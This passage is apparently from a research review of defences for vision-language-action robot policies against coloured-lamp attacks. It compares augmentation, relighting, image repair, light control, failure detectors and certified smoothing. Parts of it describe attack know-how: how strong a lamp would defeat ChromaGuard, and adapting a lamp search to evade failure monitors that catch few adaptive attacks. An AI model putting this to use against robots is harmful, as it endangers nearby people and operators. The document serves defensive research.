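ChromaGuard again did best over 40 attempts per condition. This is a little surprising, but multiplying the saturation of the whole image usually leaves the pink ball paler than the red one, so the two can still be told apart. Under the spotlight, the policy grasped a ball every time, but it sometimes confused the two colours and took the wrong ball in 11 attempts.

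### Why keeping hue can help against a coloured lamp

ChromaGuard works against a coloured lamp even though the lamp shifts hues and ChromaGuard's training never includes shifted hues. The paper does not explain in detail why. One likely reason is that the lamp in these tests left enough of the original hue to identify the balls, and caused most of its damage in ways other than shifting hue.

Suppose white room light records as 0.2 in each channel, and a pure red lamp adds 0.8 to the red channel. A blue ball that reflects 10% of red and green light and 80% of blue then records as (0.1, 0.02, 0.16). Its hue moves from 240 to about 274 degrees, from blue to violet. The red ball stays at 0 degrees (the same as 360), so the two balls are still 86 degrees apart. The lamp also turns white surfaces red, changes the brightness of different areas and casts new shadows. A policy that has learned to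 tolerate the changes in brightness and contrast could still tell the balls apart by hue.

The undefended SmolVLA policy's errors fit this explanation, because only a minority of its failures under the spotlight were wrong-ball grasps. In most of the others, the arm presumably failed to grasp or place a ball at all, and information about hue can't prevent that.

*RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of robot recordings made under controlled lamps, trained Diffusion Policy to stack a red, a green and a blue cube under purple light. It then changed the light and measured how far the policy misjudged each cube's position as the gripper closed. Halving the light's blue component raised the error for the green cube from 13 to 22 millimetres, and halving the overall intensity raised the error for the red cube from 12 to 25. In most failures, the gripper closed without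 securing the cube. With 20 attempts per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but they show that changed light can make a grasp fail without making the policy confuse colours.

To find out which parts of ChromaGuard matter, Watanabe and colleagues left further properties unchanged one at a time. They ran 40 two-ball attempts for each variant and 80 for the full recipe.

| Properties left unchanged | Normal light | Spotlight |
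|---|---|---|
| Hue only (ChromaGuard) | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Hue and saturation | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Hue and contrast | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Hue and sharpness | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Hue and brightness | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Hue, with narrower ranges for saturation and brightness | 82.5% | 45.0% |

None of the variants grasped the wrong ball in normal light, which is good evidence that hue shifts caused the problem in Naive-Aug. Brightness changes add the most resistance, which fits the explanation above. Saturation changes make no measurable difference. This rules out another plausible explanation, that raising saturation strengthens faint tints in the training images and so prepares the policy for coloured lamps.

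The result for sharpness is harder to explain, because a lamp doesn't obviously change how sharp an image is. The table has only one result per variant, and training the same policy twice can give different results. Repeated training runs would show whether sharpness matters.

If the explanation is right, an attacker might be able to defeat ChromaGuard with a lamp strong enough to remove most of the difference in hue. In the example above, a pure red lamp twelve times as strong as the room light would still leave the two balls 35 degrees apart in hue, and bringing them within 10 degrees would take a lamp 42 times as strong as the room light. Switching off the room light first would make this much easier. Watanabe and colleagues do not report a new lamp search against each defended policy for the physical tests. The 88.8% is therefore a success rate against one lamp, and an attacker who knew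 about the defence might find one that lowers this rate further.

### Changing colours the way light does

A third option, between shifting hues freely and leaving them alone, is to change colours only as real light would. The simplest version multiplies each colour channel by the new light's value in that channel. This shifts the hues of objects together, so it can't turn a red ball green while turning a blue one red.

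In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) tried this on image recognition. They altered the colours of photographs to simulate light from a glowing body at 3,000 to 15,000 kelvin, roughly the range from a warm indoor lamp to blue sky. They trained models to give differently altered copies of a photograph the same internal description, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify images from those descriptions. The table shows its accuracy on everyday objects and on flower species, for which colour is an important cue.

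| Changes during training | Everyday objects | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| The same, plus random greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Realistic light colours, brightness and contrast | 47.3% | 42.8% |

Training with the usual recipe, which includes greyscale images, gives the highest accuracy on everyday objects and the lowest on flowers. Removing the greyscale images raises accuracy on flowers by seven points, and leaving hue and saturation unchanged adds another five. Altering hue and saturation therefore does the same kind of harm here as it did with the two balls, but less of it. Training with realistic light colours kept the benefit for flowers. In a separate test on birds, fruit and vegetables, it also kept accuracy steady from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin, while accuracy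 with the usual recipe fell as the light moved away from white.

The harm depends on what other cues are available. With larger photographs, the usual recipe scored 93.2% on flowers and realistic light colours scored 90.3%, probably because shape and texture were then enough to identify the flowers. Zini and colleagues also joined the descriptions from two models, one trained with each recipe, and the pair beat either model alone on all five sets of larger photographs. A policy might therefore avoid the trade-off by using one description that ignores colour and another that preserves it, though this would require a second image model. The study did not test robots, and its range of light colours does not include pure red, green or blue.

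### Relighting whole recordings

Multiplying colour channels does not move shadows or highlights. Moving them requires software to estimate the shapes and materials in the scene. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* presents a method that estimates these for the first image of a recording, calculates how that image would look under a new light, and uses a video-generating model to apply the new light to the remaining images. The recorded movements stay the same.

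The researchers relit ten of 200 demonstrations under six kinds of light, then trained a simple policy on the 200 originals and the 60 relit copies. The arm had one fixed camera and was tested on two tasks, putting a plastic pear on a plate and fitting a square nut over a peg. For comparison, they trained one version of the same policy with ordinary colour changes and another with none. The table combines the results of both tasks, with 120 attempts per group of lights for each kind of training.

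| Training | Side, regional and dim light: task completed | Red, green and blue light: object reached | Red, green and blue light: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary colour changes | 11 | 18 | 0 |
| Relit recordings | 45 | 106 | 3 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 38.75 points over training without colour changes, but this average gives reaching the object as much weight as completing the task. The number of completed tasks rises from 21 to 48 of 240 attempts, a gain of 11 points. Under coloured lamps, the arm trained on relit images learned where to go but almost never completed the task, typically hovering above the object with its gripper open. The researchers suspect the cause was strong reflections from the lamp, which their relit images did not reproduce.

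They also matched the relit recordings to the six lights used in the test. Matching helps someone who knows the light in the room where the robot will work, but an attacker chooses the lamp after training.

Jin and colleagues avoid estimating shapes and materials by recording the same movement under several lamps and adding the images together. This works because the light from two lamps adds up at the sensor. From recordings under red and blue light, for example, they produced recordings under purple light. The images have to be added using raw sensor values. Averaging raw values of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.5, but averaging them after gamma encoding gives the equivalent of a raw value of only 0.39.

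Policies trained on these mixtures did nearly as well as policies trained on real recordings under the same light. Their success rates were 65% versus 70% at stacking the coloured cubes, 80% versus 95% at hanging up a ring, and 25% versus 35% at sorting shiny objects. Real recordings gave better results on all three tasks, but with 20 attempts each, none of the differences is clearly more than chance. The method needs a robot that can repeat its movements exactly under each lamp. The test light matched the training light, so the results do not show that the mixtures help under light outside the training set.

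### Forgetting the original light

Further training on relit recordings can make a policy perform worse in the light it already handled. In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this on an arm with a wrist camera that had to insert a USB plug. Its policy had learned by trial and error, with a person stepping in to correct it. They relit the recordings from that training under four new lights and continued training the policy without using the robot.

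| Further training | Original light | Changed light |
|---|---|---|
| Relit recordings, no safeguards | 33% | 57% |
| With most of the policy's own original recordings kept in the mix | 77% | 67% |
| Also penalising drift from the original policy | 100% | 100% |

The penalties keep the policy's image descriptions and movements close to the originals on the human demonstrations. With both safeguards, success under a strong change of lighting rose from 43% to 100% for inserting a memory module, 50% to 100% for inserting the USB plug, 33% to 87% for wiping a table and 13% to 83% for operating a circuit breaker. The lighting conditions included spotlights, window light and whole-room changes.

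These are the best results for relighting on a real arm, but they do not show that relighting was necessary. Zhang and colleagues argue that simple colour changes can't reproduce moving shadows and highlights, but none of the methods they compare adds such changes to the training images. ChromaGuard achieved a similar recovery by randomly varying brightness, contrast and sharpness. Relighting is also slow, taking almost seven hours for 8,000 steps from one camera. The USB results are somewhat inflated because the researchers used that task to choose the share of original recordings, so the other three tasks are a better guide.

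*Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation* (2025) compares realistic lighting with ordinary colour changes, using artificial demonstrations made from a three-dimensional model of the scene. Policies trained on 3,200 of these demonstrations, with varied lighting and object positions, averaged over 80% success across three tasks in five lighting set-ups. This was clearly better than policies trained on real recordings with colour changes. The artificial demonstrations also varied in other ways, so lighting may not account for all of the advantage. Policies trained on artificial demonstrations with varied positions but constant lighting did worse, though they had only 1,800 demonstrations.

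A policy can gain some resistance to lighting changes without training on altered lighting. The method in *RoboAug* (2026) replaces the background of each image and trains the policy to recognise the regions containing relevant objects. On one task, the policy succeeded in 75% of attempts under unfamiliar lighting, compared with 30% for GenAug, an earlier augmentation method. A lamp that mainly changes the appearance of the table and background may do less harm if the policy has learned which parts of the image matter.

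None of these relighting studies tested whether the policy could still choose an object by colour under an unfamiliar lamp. *RoboLight*'s stacking task requires colour, but its relit training data matched the test light. The other relighting tests mostly used tasks that a policy could solve using shape and position. The same is true of LIBERO, where Naive-Aug also looked harmless. The two-ball task could be run with relit recordings, realistic light colours and ChromaGuard, with a new lamp search against each. This would show whether realistic lighting preserves the use of colour better than leaving hue unchanged.

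## Protection that does not retrain the policy

Retraining a policy requires access to its weights, suitable recordings and time. Watanabe and colleagues needed about two days on one graphics card to train each SmolVLA model for their physical arm. Owners who can't retrain can try to protect the robot without changing the policy, by repairing the image, controlling the light that reaches the camera, stopping the arm when a detector raises an alarm, or limiting how fast and how far the arm moves.

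Liu and colleagues collected 61 studies of defences up to August 2026 and found that they concentrated on checking the robot's actions and monitoring it at run time. Much of this work deals with printed patches, camera faults or unfamiliar objects, so judging its value against light-based attacks requires some inference.

### Repairing the image

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, placed a separate network between the camera and the policy. They trained it on pairs of simulated images, one clean and one artificially damaged, to turn the damaged image back into the clean one:

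loss = 10 × pixel difference + structural difference + 0.05 × adversarial loss

The last term is high when a second network can distinguish the repaired image from a real one, which discourages blur. The repair takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image.

The table shows success rates on LIBERO-10.

| Image | π0.5 | π0.5 with repair | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
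| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Random noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |
| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Black lines over a fifth | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
| Water drops on the lens | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |

None of the five kinds of image damage changes the brightness, colour or direction of the light. The repair almost fully restored π0.5's success except under noise, where it made performance worse. It also made SmolVLA perform worse on undamaged images, and Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching the repair on only when a detector finds damage.

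These results may not carry over to light. The black square removes the centre of the image completely, yet π0.5 recovered to 89% because the repair network had trained on scenes from the same ten tasks and could fill the gap with what is usually there. If a red lamp erases the difference between a red and a blue ball, the network can only guess which is which, and in a task where the balls change places it would be wrong half the time. Repair is more likely to work against a tint that leaves some colour information in the image.

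*RECLAIM* (2026) uses the policy's attention to decide which part of the image to alter. It raised the policy's success rate from 0% to 53% under one printed-patch attack. Unlike a patch, which covers one region, a lamp can tint the whole table, leaving no small region to remove.

### Controlling the light and the sensor

The most direct protection is an opaque screen around the workspace, with the robot's own lamps inside. It blocks spotlights, projectors and lasers from outside, but doesn't stop someone who can reach the lamps or their controls. Where a screen is impractical, stronger white light helps. In the earlier two-ball example, a red lamp had to be about twelve times as strong as the room light before the camera recorded both balls as red. If the owner makes the white light ten times stronger, the attacker's lamp has to be ten times stronger too.

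Flashing the robot's own lamp achieves a similar effect with less light. Suppose a camera normally exposes each image for 20 milliseconds. If the lamp delivers the same amount of light in a 1-millisecond flash and the camera exposes only during the flash, a steady outside lamp contributes a twentieth as much light as before. This works best with a camera that exposes all rows at once, and an attacker could defeat it by pulsing a lamp in step with the flash.

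The camera can also take one image with the robot's lamp on and one with it off, and subtract the second from the first. For a blue ball under an outside red lamp, this might give:

(0.13, 0.05, 0.40) − (0.08, 0, 0) = (0.05, 0.05, 0.40)

Subtracting one exposure from the other cancels the red light. This requires raw sensor values, and it fails if the lamp saturates the image or flickers, or if the arm moves much between the two exposures. With all of these methods, the robot's lamps should match the light in the training recordings, because otherwise the protection itself causes a distribution shift.

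An optical filter in front of the lens can block all light except a narrow band that the robot's own lamp emits. The resulting image has no useful colour, and undefended SmolVLA succeeded in at most 10% of attempts on grey images. A filter that blocks only one laser wavelength keeps most of the colour, but an attacker can use a different wavelength.

Depth cameras measure distance instead of colour, so a visible tint affects them less. They differ in how much they depend on light:

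- Passive stereo cameras compare two ordinary images and emit no light. Darkness, glare and plain surfaces can all disturb them.
- Structured-light cameras project an infrared pattern and measure how objects distort it.
- Active stereo cameras project infrared texture to make two images easier to match.
- Time-of-flight cameras and lidar emit infrared light and time its return.

Sunlight, halogen lamps and infrared lasers can disturb the last three, while a coloured LED lamp should have less effect because it emits little infrared. Depth data can't distinguish two balls that differ only in colour. A policy trained on colour images can't use depth data without further training, but a separate program could use it to check that an object is where the gripper is heading.

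Light outside the gripper doesn't change a force reading or the measured gap between the fingers. If the fingers close completely, they have missed the object. Checking for this would catch many of the failures in *RoboLight*, where the gripper usually closed without securing the cube, but it would not detect that the robot had firmly grasped the wrong ball.

### Detecting unfamiliar light

The simplest detector compares the brightness and colour of each image with those of the training recordings. Automatic exposure can hide a lighting change from this check, as it probably did in Cowling's dark room, where the front camera's image was only 3% darker. The camera's exposure and white-balance settings are a better signal, since the camera has to adjust them when the lighting changes. Detecting a spotlight also calls for comparing separate regions of the image.

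Unfamiliar light does not always cause failure, so *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) separates the question of whether a scene is unfamiliar from whether the robot will fail. Before OpenVLA's first movement, a detector uses the model's internal representation of the image and instruction to classify the scene as familiar or unfamiliar. Zhu, Liu and Liu tested the detector on LIBERO-Spatial with changes taken from LIBERO-Plus, each time on a task left out of its training.

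The detector flagged 72.5% of the scenes with changed light and 6.2% of the normal ones. If the light changes in one attempt out of 100, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false, not counting those set off by other kinds of change. The detector had also trained on the same kinds of change that it was tested on. Across all seven kinds, it scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a simpler method that used only normal scenes scored 0.82. An attacker's lamp may not resemble any of the training examples. The detector also checks only the first image, so it would miss a lamp that comes on later.

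A second stage predicts failure from the movements so far and from the policy's internal activations, the numbers it computes when choosing an action. After 60 actions, it flagged 71% of the attempts that later failed and 13% of those that succeeded. Stopping each attempt at the first alarm within those 60 actions would catch 84% of the failures but interrupt 51% of the successes. At the 0.18 seconds per action that Zhu and colleagues measured, 60 actions would take a real arm almost 11 seconds.

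### Detecting that the policy is failing

Other detectors don't try to recognise the cause. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two scores that need no examples of failure. The first measures how far the policy's internal features f lie from those it had on its training data:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. If a single feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives a score of (6 ÷ 2)² = 9. The second score compares the actions that successive plans specify for the same moments. If those actions keep differing, the policy is probably failing.

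The method added only about 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 milliseconds, and it often matched or beat much slower detectors. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Plus with all the changes pooled, so its performance under changed light is unknown. The second score needs overlapping plans, so it can't be used on an arm that completes all 50 actions before taking new images. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the method can miss confident errors, such as ignoring an instruction. It could miss a smooth grasp of the wrong ball for the same reason.

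Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a failure detector on attempts in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. They then changed the strength of the red, green and blue channels, but recorded no failures in 100 attempts, so the test could not show whether the detector works under colour changes. The absence of failures is hard to believe because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 attempts with normal images in the same study. The detector ranked moments before a failure very well under the black rectangle (0.97 on the same scale from chance to perfect) and less well when the image shifted (0.69). It raised 3.3 false warnings per attempt on normal images.

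An alarm threshold set under one set of conditions can also become unreliable under another, as Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAFECAST*. They added attempts with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions when training the detector and setting its threshold. On a real arm running π0, this raised the detector's F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. But a rule that always predicts failure scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. The test included changed lighting, again mixed with other changes.

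*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports a detector whose stated limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs on new tasks, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. Results on new tasks do not show whether the limits would hold under new lighting.

Some owners may prefer a separate vision-language model as a supervisor, but *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj et al., 2026) found that simple readings of π0.5's internal activations detected failed tasks as well or better. A supervisor that uses the same camera as the policy also receives the same spoiled image, so a second camera outside the beam may matter more than a second model.

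### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can look for an input that makes the robot fail without triggering a monitor. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor that compares a model's written plan with its actions. The monitor caught every attack that swapped one object's name for another in the text. It caught only 6.7% of attacks adapted to evade it, at a setting that flags 10% of normal cases. It also did not reliably detect any of the tested image changes. One likely explanation is that a misleading image produces a wrong plan and wrong actions that match it.

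Checking visual information against the robot's joint positions worked better. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could avoid it only by weakening the attack, eventually to the level of random noise. But those attacks disturbed how the policy perceived the robot. A lamp that makes two balls look alike may not do that, so the detector might miss it.

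An attacker could adapt FLARE's search to evade the detector by subtracting a penalty from a lamp's score each time the detector raises an alarm. The attacker can adjust only six settings, which gives fewer ways to avoid detection than editing every pixel, but a few harmful lamps may still go undetected. Testing a detector against this adapted search would be much more informative than testing it on ordinary lighting changes.

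Even a correct alarm can come too late. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that once an attack ends, the policy has to continue from wherever the arm and objects have ended up. For example, an object knocked off the table during the attack will still be off the table after the lamp is switched off.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Randomised smoothing can prove that a model's answer won't change under any alteration up to a certain size. For a classifier, the software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, it stays the same for every alteration smaller than:

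R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, R is 0.47. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so brightening all of them by the same amount d has a size of 388 × d. The guarantee therefore covers a uniform change of only 0.0012, which is less than a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale and too small to protect against a lamp.

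A better method multiplies the whole image by random brightness factors instead of randomising each pixel separately. If the logarithms of these factors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same formula covers every uniform change from half to twice the original brightness, ignoring clipping and rounding. Using a separate factor for each colour channel can also cover mild tints. The red lamp from the earlier example, which cuts green and blue to a twentieth, is about six times too large a change on the logarithmic scale. The proof also excludes spotlights and moving shadows, because they don't affect the whole image equally.

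A guarantee for one image does not extend to a whole attempt, for several other reasons. A policy outputs movements instead of labels, so smoothing usually only limits how much a movement can change. Even a small change leads to a different next image, which the first guarantee did not cover. The probability p is also an estimate. If each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, the chance that all of them hold over 220 images could be as low as 80%. The guarantee also covers only whether the policy acts consistently, so a policy that reliably takes the wrong ball can pass.

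Computation time is another obstacle. OpenVLA takes 0.18 seconds per action, so running it on 1,000 copies one after another would take three minutes for each movement. The policy also has to work on the altered copies. In the image-repair study, π0.5 lost three points under noise with σ = 0.2, but SmolVLA fell from 43% to 13%. Watanabe and colleagues suggest combining smoothing with ChromaGuard but leave this for future work. Li and colleagues list guarantees for whole robot trajectories among the field's open problems.

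### Limits that do not depend on the camera

The last protection is a controller that limits the arm's speed, force and reach whatever the policy commands. It relies on joint sensors and motor currents, which a lamp doesn't affect. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second has a sixteenth of the energy it has at 1 metre per second. A speed limit also gives a detector more time, because the slower arm can travel at most about 43 centimetres during a 1.7-second chunk of actions, compared with 1.7 metres for the faster one.

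Limiting the arm's reach may help less than FLARE's trajectory errors suggest. Under the optimised lamps, the arm's largest deviation from its normal path in each failed attempt averaged 51 to 84 centimetres, depending on the suite. But two points inside a permitted area of 80 by 60 centimetres can be a metre apart, so the arm could stray that far and hit a person's hand without leaving the area. Keeping people out of the area or limiting the force of contact would still protect them.

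The light curtains and laser scanners that stop the arm when someone approaches also use light. Safety-rated ones are designed to stop the machine if interference prevents them from working, so dazzling them should halt the robot.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, follows this approach. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It calls for a risk assessment and reliable safety functions, including emergency and protective stops and, where the risks require them, limits on speed and space. It also incorporates earlier guidance on contact between people and robots and covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could endanger someone. It does not set a minimum success rate for a learned policy under unfamiliar light.

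From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, to the extent appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Manufacturers would almost certainly have to address a lamp that can make the arm swing at people. The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, though it is debatable whether this covers a policy that stops learning once installed. Safety components that use self-evolving machine learning need an outside assessment, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the policy out of the safety system.

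Both sets of rules are mainly about preventing injury. An attacker may only want to keep the robot from finishing its work, and a robot that stops safely every time someone switches on a red lamp could satisfy both sets of rules without ever finishing.
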